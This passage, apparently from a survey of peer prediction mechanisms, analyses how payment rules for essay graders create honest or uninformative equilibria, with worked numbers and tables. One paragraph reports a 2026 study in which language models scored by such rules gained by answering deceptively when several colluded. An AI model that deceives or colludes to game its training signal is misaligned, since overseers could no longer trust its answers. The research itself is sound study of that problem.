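A poor impression raises the chance that a peer also had one from 0.25 to 0.34, and the new rule pays for that increase. With two signals, honesty is a strict equilibrium whenever seeing either signal makes a peer more likely to have seen it too, even if the peer is still more likely to have seen the other. But two honest graders earn only 0.045 per essay here, so a match must be worth about 22 times the effort of reading to make reading worthwhile, compared with about 4 times in the first example.

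Constant reports are still equilibria. If everyone else always enters 1, a grader earns zero whatever she enters, so she has no reason to change. But she also loses nothing by changing, whereas under output agreement she would lose the whole reward.

The rule works only if A and B come from the same pool and graders treat them alike. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) adds that graders must not know which essays will earn the reward and which will determine the penalty. A designer can ensure this by choosing them at random after grading.

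### The cutoff returns to the middle

Now suppose again that graders perceive quality on a continuous scale and report H above a cutoff τ and L otherwise. Let F(τ) be the share of all signals at or below τ, which is also the probability that a peer gives an L to an unrelated essay. A grader with signal x then expects to earn

P(τ; x) − F(τ) by reporting L, and F(τ) − P(τ; x) by reporting H,

where P(τ; x) is the probability that her peer reports L on the same essay. She prefers L when P is above F(τ), where under OA she preferred it when P was above 1/2. Frongillo and colleagues repeat their OA proof with this one change. A finite cutoff can be an equilibrium only if

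G(τ) = F(τ),

and if P falls as x rises, every such cutoff is an equilibrium. A grader at the cutoff must think that a peer is as likely to report L on this essay as on any other.

If G is above F, a borderline grader prefers L and the cutoff τ rises. If G is below F, she prefers H and the cutoff falls. The equilibrium is therefore stable if G − F falls as τ rises through it, and unstable if G − F rises. One sentence in the paper's main text reverses this condition, but the proof and the plot both show that G − F must fall for stability.

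When signals follow a bell curve, G and F both equal 1/2 at zero, and F is further from 1/2 than G everywhere else. In the running example, two graders' signals correlate at ρ = 1/2. With a cutoff of 0.1, a grader exactly at the cutoff expects her peer to report L with probability 0.516. Under OA she would report L, because that probability is above 1/2. Now H pays her more, because 0.516 is slightly below the overall share of L reports, 0.528.

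The best response to τ follows from setting P(τ; τ̂) equal to F(τ). In the Gaussian model this gives (τ − ρτ̂) / √(1 − ρ²) = τ, and so

τ̂ = τ · (1 − √(1 − ρ²)) / ρ.

With ρ = 1/2, the best response τ̂ to a cutoff τ is about 0.27τ, compared with 2τ under OA. Under the threshold model's equation of motion, dτ/dt = τ̂ − τ, the cutoff's distance from 0 therefore halves about every 0.95 units of time, whereas under OA it doubled every 0.69. The only stable cutoff is 0, and every finite starting point leads there.

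Noisy graders are also less of a threat. When everyone else uses a cutoff of 0.1, the noisiest graders raise theirs the most under OA. Under the new rule, a similar calculation gives a cutoff of 0.026 for a grader with twice the usual noise and 0.028 for one with half the usual noise, so both help to bring the cutoff back down.

The reversal doesn't depend on the bell curve. OA drifts to a constant report if a grader with an extreme impression of an essay expects her peers to have a less extreme one. Under the new rule, both constant reports are unstable and at least one finite cutoff is stable if a grader with a very good impression expects her peers to rank the essay higher than essays in general, and one with a very bad impression expects them to rank it lower. Both conditions can easily hold at once, because her peers may like an outstanding essay less than she did but still more than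 they like most essays.

### Half the essays, whatever the teacher asks

A teacher who wants H to mark the top 30% of signals announces a cutoff of 0.74. This time, graders drift towards leniency. Hs are rare, so a grader who reports one seldom matches the grade on an unrelated essay. Every grader with a signal between about 0.2 and 0.74 therefore does better by reporting H. The table shows the share of essays that get an H under each rule in the running example.

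| Time since the announcement | OA | Agreement above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 8% | 40% |
| 2 | under 0.01% | 45% |
| 3 | 0% | 48% |
| 4 | 0% | 49% |

Half the essays get an H whatever standard the teacher announces. The grades are informative because they separate better essays from worse ones, but half the students would get an L even in a course where nearly everyone does acceptable work. Frongillo and colleagues describe the rule as robust but inflexible.

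Other quality distributions move the stable cutoff but give the teacher little more control over it. If quality is skewed, with a few outstanding essays, the cutoff settles above the median, so fewer than half the essays get an H. If essays fall into two equal clusters, the cutoff settles between them. With three clusters and precise enough signals, the teacher can choose between the same two stable cutoffs as under OA, but graders whose starting cutoff is too extreme no longer drift toward giving every essay the same grade.

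The teacher has slightly more choice when graders perceive only a few distinct levels of quality. With an even number of equally common levels and fairly noisy graders, the only informative equilibrium gives an H to the top half. With five levels there are two, one that gives an H to the top two levels and one that gives it to the top three, so the teacher can choose between 40% and 60%. Other cutoffs become stable only when graders disagree much less, and the agreement required rises with the number of levels. OA had no stable informative cutoff with an odd number of levels and fairly noisy graders.

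### When neighbouring grades go together

The rule needs a further change if the form offers more than two grades. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues show that paying only for identical grades favours honesty over every other joint strategy if each impression a grader can have makes every different impression less likely in a peer. That condition is reasonable when graders say whether the animal in a photograph swims, flies or walks. It often fails for grades, because a grader who thinks an essay deserves a 2 out of 5 has reason to think a peer may give it a 1 or a 3. In the online-course data used for the earlier population simulations, the condition held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none of those with four or five.

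When only agreement above chance is paid, graders can gain by merging grades. In the earlier three-grade example, weak and medium essays are hard to tell apart. Two honest graders match 51.6% of the time on the same essay and 33.7% of the time on different ones, so they earn the difference, 0.179. If both enter "weak" for essays they judge weak or medium, the match rates rise to 76.4% and 52.9%, and they earn 0.235, about a third more.

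*Correlated Agreement* (CA), proposed by Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, removes this gain by widening what counts as a match. The designer counts a pair of grades as a match, for both the reward and the penalty, if two graders give that pair more often to the same essay than to two different essays. In the example, "weak" and "medium" now match, and honest graders earn 0.235 without merging any grades.

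Honest reporting pays at least as well as any other joint strategy. Let Δ be the table that gives, for each pair of impressions, how much more often the two occur on the same essay than on different essays. A pair of graders earns the sum of the entries of Δ for which their reports count as a match. Honest graders collect every positive entry and no negative one, which is the largest sum possible. A constant report collects whole rows or columns of Δ, each of which sums to zero, so it earns nothing.

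CA removes the incentive to merge grades but doesn't always create one to keep them apart. If "ape" and "monkey" go together with exactly the same labels, someone who calls every ape a monkey earns as much as someone who distinguishes them. Roughly half the course questions had grades that could be confused in this way without reducing the grader's pay. The designer also needs to know which pairs of labels go together. She can estimate this from the reports, using one half of the tasks to decide what counts as a match in the other half, but this takes many tasks.

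### Two other ways to discount chance

In the *Robust Bayesian Truth Serum* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012), each grader reports a grade and her estimate of the share of Hs among all graders. To score Ruth's grade, the mechanism takes Omar's estimate, moves it up a little if Ruth reported H and down a little if she reported L, and scores the result by how well it predicts a third grader's report. It then scores Ruth's own estimate against the same report. Ruth should report H if she expects Omar's estimate to be too low. She usually does when she has a good impression of the essay, because she expects Omar's impression to be closer to average than hers.

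Kong's *determinant mechanism* (2020) uses four essays that both graders have read, split into two pairs. A pair scores +1 if both graders give one essay an H and the other an L in the same order, −1 if they give them in opposite orders, and 0 if either grader gives both essays the same grade. Each grader earns the product of the two scores, so a grader who gives every essay the same grade always earns zero. Honest grading earns the most on average whatever rule a peer uses, as long as the peer applies the same rule to every essay separately. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) proves that for n possible answers, no mechanism with this guarantee and nontrivial payments can use fewer than 2n tasks, so four is the minimum for two grades.

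Frongillo and colleagues analyse both mechanisms with bell-curve signals, but for the determinant mechanism they consider only graders who use one cutoff for every essay. The results for ρ = 1/2 are much like those for the simpler rule.

| Mechanism | A borderline grader compares her peer's chance of reporting L with | Best response to a cutoff τ | An error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OA | 1/2 | 2τ | doubles every 0.69 units of time |
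| Agreement above chance | the share of Ls on all essays | 0.27τ | halves every 0.95 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | the chance she expects another grader to estimate | 0.38τ | halves every 1.12 |
| Determinant mechanism | the share of Ls on all essays | 0.27τ | halves every 0.95 |

The last three all have 0 as their only stable cutoff. The truth serum reaches 0 a little more slowly, which Frongillo and colleagues see as a small advantage because the designer has more time to notice and restate the standard. When essays form three or more clusters, the serum also starts to offer a choice of cutoffs at noisier signals than the other two do. But it requires people to state probabilities, which Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues expect to hinder its adoption.

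### Collecting four grades and keeping two

None of these rules lets the teacher set the standard with two grades, so Frongillo and colleagues suggest having graders choose among three or four grades and paying them for those choices under CA. The teacher then decides which grades count as H. Her decision doesn't affect anyone's pay, so graders have no reason to respond to it.

If graders choose among three grades and are paid only when their grades match, they settle on two cutoffs, −c and c, provided the precision of their noise (1 divided by its variance) is above 1.5. At a precision of 2, Frongillo and colleagues put the cutoffs at about ±0.5, but solving their equilibrium condition numerically gives about ±0.4. The teacher can then count only the top grade as H, which covers about 37% of essays, or the top two, which cover about 63%. The announced cutoffs must be roughly right, because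 there are also stable outcomes in which graders stop using the lowest or highest grade and split the rest at 0. Below a precision of 1.5, as in the running example, graders stop using the middle grade and return to a single cutoff at 0. Using four grades requires a precision of about 4, and the required precision grows roughly with the square of the number of grades.

Noisy graders need a more forgiving rule, in which neighbouring grades also count as a match. This rule doesn't work with three grades, because the middle one matches everything. A grader who enters it always earns the reward and incurs the penalty, which cancel out, so she soon stops using it. With four grades, there is a stable set of three cutoffs at almost any level of noise. At a precision of 1, Frongillo and colleagues find them at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73.

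At the top cutoff, a grader is indifferent between reporting a 3 and a 4. Both earn the same unless her peer reports a 2, which matches a 3 but not a 4. She is therefore indifferent when her peer is as likely to give a 2 to this essay as to any other. At a cutoff of 0.73, both probabilities are about 0.197, so the condition holds.

| Grades collected | What counts as a match | Precision of the noise | Stable cutoffs | Shares of Hs the teacher can choose |
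|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | identical | any | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | identical | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | identical | 2 | about ±0.4 | 37%, 63% |
| 4 | identical or neighbouring | 1 | −0.73, 0, 0.73 | 30%, 50%, 70% |

The last row happens to match what the teacher in the running example wanted. If she collects four grades and counts only a 4 as an H, about 30% of essays get an H, and graders have no reason to move away from that standard.

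She still chooses from a short list she did not write, and she can predict what is on it only if she knows how noisy her graders are. The cutoffs are also relative to the class, as under OA, so if every essay improved by the same amount, the same 30% would still get an H. Frongillo and colleagues found these equilibria numerically for bell-curve signals and have not tested the method with people.

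### Learning from one's own pay

Honest reporting also does better under these rules when people learn by trial and error. Feng and colleagues proved that two learners with two possible signals end up either both honest or both swapping the labels, and their proof shows why. In each round, Ruth earns 1 if her report matches Omar's and loses 1 if it matches his report from the round before, so the previous round serves as the unrelated task. Each player keeps a running total of what each option would have earned, and the higher an option's total, the more likely the player is to choose it next.

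The proof rests on two facts about these totals. First, the total for a constant report stays between −1 and 1 however long the game lasts. If Ruth had always entered 1, she would have gained a point each time Omar entered a 1 and lost a point one round later for the same 1, so all but the last of these cancel. Second, the totals for honesty and for swapping labels always sum to zero, since whenever one matches, the other doesn't. At least one of them is therefore always zero or higher, and Ruth keeps trying it.

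In the first worked example, if Omar is mostly honest, Ruth's total for honesty grows by about 0.245 a round and reaches around 24 after 100 rounds, far ahead of her total for any constant report. This makes Ruth more likely to be honest, which in turn raises Omar's total for honesty. If one of them is honest while the other swaps labels, both lose on average until one changes strategy. A designer who knows which answer is more common can tell whether the pair has settled on honesty or on swapping.

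The theorem covers several standard learning rules, including multiplicative weights and a rule that adds random noise to the totals and picks the highest. Feng and colleagues' result that some no-regret players never settle on honesty also applies to CA. Conversely, players who settle on honesty under CA have no regret.

The theorem also requires both kinds of agreement to be more common than either kind of disagreement. The generous graders don't meet this condition, since they agree on a 0 for 8.5% of essays while each kind of disagreement occurs for 16.5%. Feng and colleagues have acknowledged that the signal probabilities in their code violated the theorem's assumptions, so their simulations don't settle such cases. The theorem doesn't cover finer signals either. The threshold model suggests that learners would move to the cutoff the rule favours, but no one has proved that they would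 get there by learning from their own pay.

### Agreeing on something other than quality

Subtracting chance agreement removes the reward for giving every essay the same report, but not the reward for reports that vary with something other than the essay's quality. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues give the examples of an essay's length, its average number of syllables per word, and the colour of the top-left pixel of a picture.

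Suppose graders give an H to every essay longer than the median, which they can do without reading. They always match on the same essay and match half the time on different ones, so each earns 0.5, the most possible with two grades under this rule. In the running example, conscientious graders who use the stable cutoff of 0 match two thirds of the time on the same essay and half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.167, a third as much.

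A lone grader who switched to judging by length would earn nothing, provided length is unrelated to quality. But if a share s of graders judge by length, they earn 0.5s and the honest graders earn 0.167(1 − s), so judging by length pays more once s exceeds a quarter. Any effort spent on reading lowers that threshold. If graders copy the better-paid strategy, judging by length would take over once the threshold is passed. Graders can also converge on an uninformative signal without being dishonest. Frongillo and colleagues point out that well-meaning graders may let a task's category or reputation for difficulty influence them, and those influences are often shared.

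Graders who see all their essays at once have a simpler option, which is to enter a fixed pattern of grades without reading. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, considers the determinant mechanism when players can choose all four grades together, as a student may when she adjusts a batch of grades to avoid failing everyone. Honesty is still a best response if signals are as coarse as reports and peers grade each essay separately. But two players who both enter H, L, H, L without reading score +1 on each pair of essays and earn 1 every time. Honest players whose signals always agree, and are equally often H and L, earn only 1/4 on average. A pair scores 0 when its two essays get the same grade, which happens half the time, and the payment is the product of the two pairs' scores.

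With real-valued signals, even a grader with honest peers has a reason to adjust her grades. Suppose the standard is 0 and Ruth's impressions of the four essays are 10, −10, −10 and −1. Her honest grades, H, L, L and L, are certain to earn nothing because both essays in the second pair get an L. If she raises the last essay to an H, she earns 1 whenever her peer also gives it an H, which happens about a third of the time, and she loses almost nothing when he doesn't. She therefore gives an H to an essay she considers below standard.

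### When the average score isn't what matters

All these results assume that players care only about their average score. Zhang and colleagues point out that a student may care about a letter grade, and that many employers pay a bonus only above some threshold. Paying for agreement above chance can then fail to make honesty a player's best strategy, even if everyone else is honest.

In their example, a grader has two essays, and each serves as the unrelated essay for the other. If she always enters 0, she scores zero, because she loses on one essay whatever she gains on the other. If she is honest, then with the numbers from the first worked example her average score is 1 with probability 0.276, 0 with probability 0.693 and −1 with probability 0.031. Honesty has the higher expected score, but a grader who fails the assignment if her score is negative, and gains nothing from a positive one,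 does better by always entering the same grade.

Any truthful mechanism with bounded scores can avoid this by paying in lottery tickets. The score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize, and since a player can only win or lose, she wants the highest chance whatever her attitude to risk. But the lottery adds noise, so the reward reflects effort less reliably. Zhang and colleagues reduce the noise by holding a separate lottery for each pair of tasks. Under CA, splitting the tasks into pairs already halves how clearly the score responds to effort, and the lotteries reduce that clarity further.

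They propose *enforced agreement* as an alternative for two grades. The designer fixes how many of each grade a grader's batch must contain. If Ruth enters too many 0s, the mechanism changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the count is right, then pays her for matches as in OA. She gains nothing by overusing the common grade. Honesty is best for anyone who prefers higher scores, as long as seeing a signal makes it more likely that a peer saw the same one. In their simulations with two signals, enforced agreement usually rewarded effort more clearly than the lotteries did.

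Zhang and colleagues do not consider finer signals, but enforced agreement might also restore the teacher's standard. Suppose she fixes the number of Hs at three in every ten essays, and Ruth reads all ten before grading. Ruth's batch will contain three Hs whatever she enters, so she matches most often by giving them to the three essays she likes best. This holds for any finite cutoff her peers use, so the share of Hs stays at 30%. One drawback is that a grader who receives ten excellent essays must still give seven of them an L. Another is that if all the graders gave their Hs to the three longest essays in the batch, they would match every time.

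## Can the uninformative equilibria be removed without checking the facts?

When a rule pays only for agreement above chance, graders who all enter the same grade earn nothing, but they are still in equilibrium. Waggoner and Chen prove that nearly every rule that pays based on reports alone has an equilibrium of this kind. A designer can lower the payment in that equilibrium, but can remove the equilibrium only by checking some of the reports against a trusted source.

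### Deleting the signals

Take any mechanism without verification and remove the players' signals. Nobody reads an essay. Each player just picks a report, or a probability for each report, and the mechanism pays by the same rule as before. Waggoner and Chen show that the equilibria of this reduced game are exactly the uninformative equilibria of the original one:

1. A player with an uninformative strategy chooses her report in the same way whatever she has seen. Such a strategy is also a strategy in the game without signals, and every strategy in that game is an uninformative strategy in the original.
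2. Suppose everyone except Ruth ignores their signals. Her own signal then gives her no clue to their reports, so each report earns her the same amount on average whatever she has seen.
3. Because pay depends only on the reports, that amount is also what the report earns in the game without signals. Her best responses are therefore the same in both games, and so are the equilibria.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Every mechanism with a finite list of possible reports therefore has an uninformative equilibrium. The exceptions are odd rules, such as one that pays whoever names the largest number, which has no equilibrium.

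The theorem holds for every information structure, even if the designer knows it and tailors the payments to it. Waggoner and Chen describe the general claim as a suspected folk theorem. Jurca and Faltings (2005), Lambert and Shoham (2008) and Della Penna and Reid (2012) had already noticed uninformative equilibria, either informally or in particular mechanisms.

For example, one of the four-player rules in the candy experiment had no unanimous equilibrium, but coin tossing was still an equilibrium, because either claim pays the same if everyone tosses a coin. More than half of the players behaved roughly as if they were tossing coins.

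The equilibrium also remains possible in recent designs. In Chen and Golab's *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (2026), voters in the majority share a reward and the others share a penalty. The guarantees assume that most players report what they saw, and Chen and Golab acknowledge that the payments do not rule out everyone ignoring their signals. If everyone votes the same way regardless of signal, they all share the reward, while a lone dissenter would bear the whole penalty.

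### Making uniform reports pay less

Under output agreement (OA), uniform reports earn the maximum. A designer who knows nothing about the graders can remove this advantage by paying each grader a bonus that doesn't depend on their own report. Suppose Ruth earns 1 for matching Omar and another 1 whenever two other graders of the same essay disagree. Her grade does not affect the bonus, so her best responses stay the same. The chance that two graders match and the chance that they disagree add up to 1, so average pay is 1 whatever the graders do. In the first worked example, honest graders earn 0.75 + 0.25, and graders who always enter 1 earn 1 + 0.

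To make honesty pay strictly more, the bonus has to depend on how much the reports reveal. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) uses *information monotonicity*, the fact that two probability distributions can never move further apart when the same processing is applied to both, such as merging outcomes or replacing some at random. The paper measures the distance between distributions p and q with the Hellinger divergence, the sum of (√p − √q)² over all outcomes.

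The table applies this to the first worked example. It compares what a grader expects from a peer after seeing a 0 with what she expects after seeing a 1.

| What everyone does | Chance that a peer reports 0, after seeing 0 | Chance that a peer reports 0, after seeing 1 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.263 |
| Hides half of the 0s | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.090 |
| Always enters 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
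| Swaps the two labels | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.263 |

Kong and Schoenebeck build a *Disagreement Mechanism* on this measure. Each player gives a report and predicts what the others will report. Her pay has three parts:

- She earns a score for how well she predicts a random peer's report, minus a penalty if that peer made the same report but a different prediction. This part makes honesty a strict equilibrium. If Ruth sees a 0 but reports a 1, her honest prediction will clash with those of graders who really saw a 1.
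- The mechanism splits the players into two groups and charges each group for the other's earnings from the first part, so these earnings cancel out overall.
- She receives a bonus based on two other players. It equals the divergence between their predictions if their reports differ. If their reports are the same, any difference between their predictions reduces her pay.

Ruth controls only the first part, and that part cancels out across the population, so average pay equals the average bonus. Honest graders in the example earn 0.25 × 0.263 ≈ 0.066, and graders who always enter 1 earn nothing. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except those in which everyone relabels the signals.

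Players who use different strategies from one another can earn more than honest players. In Kong and Schoenebeck's counterexample, the number of players equals the number of possible reports. Suppose three graders use a three-grade form, and one always enters "weak", another "medium" and the last "strong". Each correctly predicts that another grader is equally likely to enter either of the other two grades. The divergence between any two of their predictions is 1, so they earn far more than honest graders, even though their grades convey nothing about the essay.

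Kong and Schoenebeck show that the advantage of such arrangements over honesty shrinks as the population grows, and is at most 4√2·m/√n with m possible reports and n players. For two grades and 1,000 graders, the bound is 0.36, more than five times the payoff from honesty in the example. The actual advantage may be smaller, but the bound guarantees little unless there are tens of thousands of graders.

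### Relabelled reports

In the last row of the table, the graders swap the labels and earn as much as honest graders. Kong and Schoenebeck call this a *permutation equilibrium*, in which everyone applies the same relabelling and is otherwise honest. They prove that a mechanism designed without knowledge of the information structure cannot always pay honest graders more than graders who relabel.

Suppose 45% of impressions in course A are 0s, as in the worked example, and course B is the same with 0 and 1 exchanged. Graders who swap labels in B submit the same reports as honest graders in A and hold the same beliefs about one another's reports. The mechanism cannot distinguish the two groups, so it pays them the same. Likewise, it pays graders who swap labels in A the same as honest graders in B. If honesty always paid more than swapping, honest graders in A would earn more than swappers in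 A, and therefore more than honest graders in B. By the same reasoning, honest graders in B would earn more than honest graders in A. Both cannot be true, so honesty cannot always pay more than swapping.

Kong and Schoenebeck regard these equilibria as unnatural and risky, because a grader should swap labels only if she is confident that the others will too. Relabelled reports are also much less harmful than uniform ones, because they contain everything the graders saw and could be decoded with a handful of verified essays.

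### Ranking equilibria does not stop the drift

A bonus that depends only on other people's reports changes how much players earn in an equilibrium but not how they move towards it. In the threshold model, a grader moves her cutoff because L and H pay her different amounts for borderline essays. The bonus is the same for both, so it doesn't affect her choice. If a designer added the disagreement bonus to OA in the bell-curve example, a cutoff of 0.1 would still rise at the same speed until every essay got an L, but average pay would stay at 1 instead of rising. The bonus also has no effect when graders copy better-paid strategies, because in a large population everyone receives it equally often.

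Agreement above chance does reverse the drift, because a grader's own report helps determine whether she incurs the penalty.

### Making honesty the natural choice

In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) aim to give players who can compare equilibria and choose one together an obvious one to choose. They call an equilibrium *focal* if it pays every player strictly more than any other equilibrium does. They start from the method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, in which the designer knows the information structure. She converts Ruth's report into a probability that Omar reports 1 (0.77 or 0.28 in the worked example), then scores that probability against his actual report with a *proper scoring rule*, under which true probabilities earn the most on average.

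On its own, this method has the same weakness as OA. Under the common Brier scoring rule, honest graders in the example earn 0.63 per essay, while those who always enter 1 earn 0.90. Kong and colleagues identify every equilibrium for two signals, including those with randomised strategies. They then choose a scoring rule under which honesty earns more than any other informative equilibrium, and modify the method slightly so that honesty also earns more than the uninformative ones.

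The designer has to choose the scoring rule carefully because honesty must earn more than every alternative at once. Suppose the designer keeps the Brier rule and adds a bonus whenever two other graders disagree. Honest graders earn more than graders who always enter 1 only if the bonus exceeds about 1.08. But with a bonus that large, graders who ignore the essay and enter 1 about half the time earn more than honest ones.

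The result also requires one signal to be more common than the other, so that relabelled reports look different from honest ones. A designer who knows the information structure can exploit that difference, which is why the impossibility result for relabelling doesn't apply. Kong and colleagues note that payment is not the only way to make honesty the natural choice. Players in the candy experiment learned only the payoffs, whereas someone running a real survey would ask people to tell the truth.

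All these rankings assume that a grader sees only one thing about each essay, but real graders also notice its length and formatting. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao and colleagues prove that when graders see more than one signal, no mechanism that works without knowing the information structure can guarantee that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium. Their argument compares two kinds of signal that the mechanism can elicit. In some environment, the irrelevant kind will pay at least as much as the kind that reflects quality. If reading an essay takes effort and noticing its length does not, graders do better by reporting length even when both signals have identical statistics.

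### Making uniform reports pay nothing

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* describes a market in which people arrive one at a time, see all earlier predictions and state a probability, such as the chance that an essay is strong. After each prediction, the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the final prediction then stands in for the truth. If the final prediction is r, a participant who moved the market from q₀ to q earns

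r log(q/q₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

She is paid for improving on the prediction before hers. The last few participants receive a flat fee instead.

In OA, the peer who determines Ruth's pay knows no more than she does, whereas here the last participant has seen her prediction and everyone's after it. Ruth might exaggerate to make later participants more confident, since confident predictions that agree pay more than hesitant ones. But her influence fades as others add information. In the first worked example, the paper's bound on how far she can expect to shift the final prediction halves with every two further graders and falls below 0.01 after 16. With enough later participants, honesty is a strict equilibrium. The proof assumes that people's signals are independent once the truth is fixed, which would fail if graders shared a superficial habit such as favouring long essays.

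If the market opens at 0.5, an honest grader who goes first earns about 0.28 on average. If everyone repeats 0.5, each scored participant earns zero because no one improves on the previous prediction. This is still a strict equilibrium. For example, if Ruth alone moves to her honest estimate of 0.82 and the final prediction is 0.5, she loses 0.26.

Uniform reporters can still receive the flat fee. If a designer plans for an average of 20 scored participants and 10 paid the flat fee, each participant has a 29% chance of receiving the fee, whatever she reports.

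Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a similar rule to score language models. A small "expert" model predicts one model's answer to a question, with and without seeing a second model's answer, and the second model's score is the improvement in log-probability. Their theorem states that honest answering is an equilibrium and scores at least as high as any other. For the answering models, the average score is the mutual information between their answers, which no transformation of the answers can increase. (The proof of this ranking does not cover the experts, whose scores would be highest if every answer were the same and therefore easy to predict.) But the theorem does not determine which equilibrium training reaches. Relabelled answers can score as high as honest ones, constant answers remain an equilibrium, and training raises a model's score against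 the answers other models currently give. In experiments with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but better when two or three were. A much smaller expert resisted deception better. A model that had learned to deceive recovered most of its lost accuracy when retrained with these scores, but three of the four participants supplying the answers were honest, so the result supports recovery in a mostly honest population. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

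### Checking a few reports

If a trusted grader also marks some of the essays, pay no longer depends only on the players' reports, so Waggoner and Chen's theorem doesn't apply. Even if every other student enters a 1, Ruth's impression of an essay still helps her predict a teaching assistant's grade.

Gao and colleagues compare two ways of using such checks and ask how often the checks are needed. In both, a teaching assistant grades an essay with some probability, and the student earns a reward for agreeing with that grade. For the remaining essays, the designer either uses peer prediction or gives a fixed reward.

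In the worked example, the teaching assistants are as accurate as the students, and students are paid on checked essays for how far their agreement with the teaching assistants exceeds chance. Students can also grade by length, which takes no effort, is unrelated to quality and splits the essays in half. The table shows the share of essays that must be checked before honesty pays at least as well as grading by length. With fixed pay, checking that share makes honesty best whatever the other students do, but with peer prediction it only makes honesty the better-paid of the two equilibria.

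| Effort of reading an essay | Fixed pay for unchecked essays | OA for unchecked essays | Agreement above chance for unchecked essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | just above 0% | 51% | 51% |
| 0.05 points | 20% | 61% | 61% |
| 0.10 points | 41% | 71% | 71% |

Gao and colleagues prove that checks with fixed pay need no more ground truth than checks combined with any of the peer prediction methods they examine. For methods that also collect predictions, they assume a symmetric scoring rule. Peer prediction gives students a reason to do what the group does. If the group grades by length, the checks have to outweigh both that reason and the effort of reading, whereas with fixed pay they only have to outweigh the effort.

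Higher rewards therefore help only the fixed-pay design. If every reward is ten times larger, effort equivalent to 0.05 points matters only as much as effort equivalent to 0.005 points did before. The fixed-pay design then needs checks on only 2% of essays, while the other two still need about 52%. Gao and colleagues assume that rewards cost the designer nothing, an assumption that fits marks or points better than money.

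The comparison also depends on how much a designer worries that students will coordinate on length. If she expects them to be honest whenever their peers are, OA needs no checks when the effort of reading is equivalent to 0.05 points, because reading is already worthwhile. Checks with fixed pay would still have to cover 20% of essays. Other comparisons of checks and peer prediction have also disagreed. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the contradictory results to differences between researchers' metrics, and shows that two of the three metrics are the same in some settings.

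### Checks and the drifting cutoff

Checks with a fixed reward also stop the drift in the threshold model, because the teaching assistants' standard does not move when the students' does. But students may settle on a different standard from the assistants'. Suppose the assistants give an H to the top 30% of signals in the bell-curve example, and students are rewarded for matching them. A student whose signal is at the assistants' cutoff expects the assistant's signal to be less extreme than hers, so she reports L. Students end up giving an H to only 15% of essays. A teacher who knows the correlation between graders can correct for this. In this example, students settle at the cutoff the teacher wants if the assistants set their own cutoff half as high.

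Mixing OA with checks weakens this anchor. Suppose a match with a peer pays as much as a match with an assistant, and the assistants check fewer than half of the essays. If all the other students always enter L, L matches more than half the time, whatever Ruth has read. Everyone entering L is therefore still an equilibrium, even if reading takes no effort.

Gao and colleagues report that a peer grading system using checks and fixed rewards worked well over three years of a large class. They also describe a design by de Alfaro and colleagues (2015) that needs fewer trusted grades. It arranges students in a tree, where trusted graders check the top layer and peer prediction rewards each layer below. The checks give the top layer a reason to be honest, which gives the next layer a reason too, and so on down, so honesty is the only equilibrium. The design requires students to know which layer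 they are in.

With finer signals, however, the standard can shift from layer to layer. If students in the bell-curve example earn a reward for matching the layer above, each layer's cutoff is twice that of the layer above. When assistants give Hs to 30% of essays, the top layer of students gives them to 15% and the next layer to 2%. If students instead earn a reward for agreement above chance, those shares are 44% and 49%.
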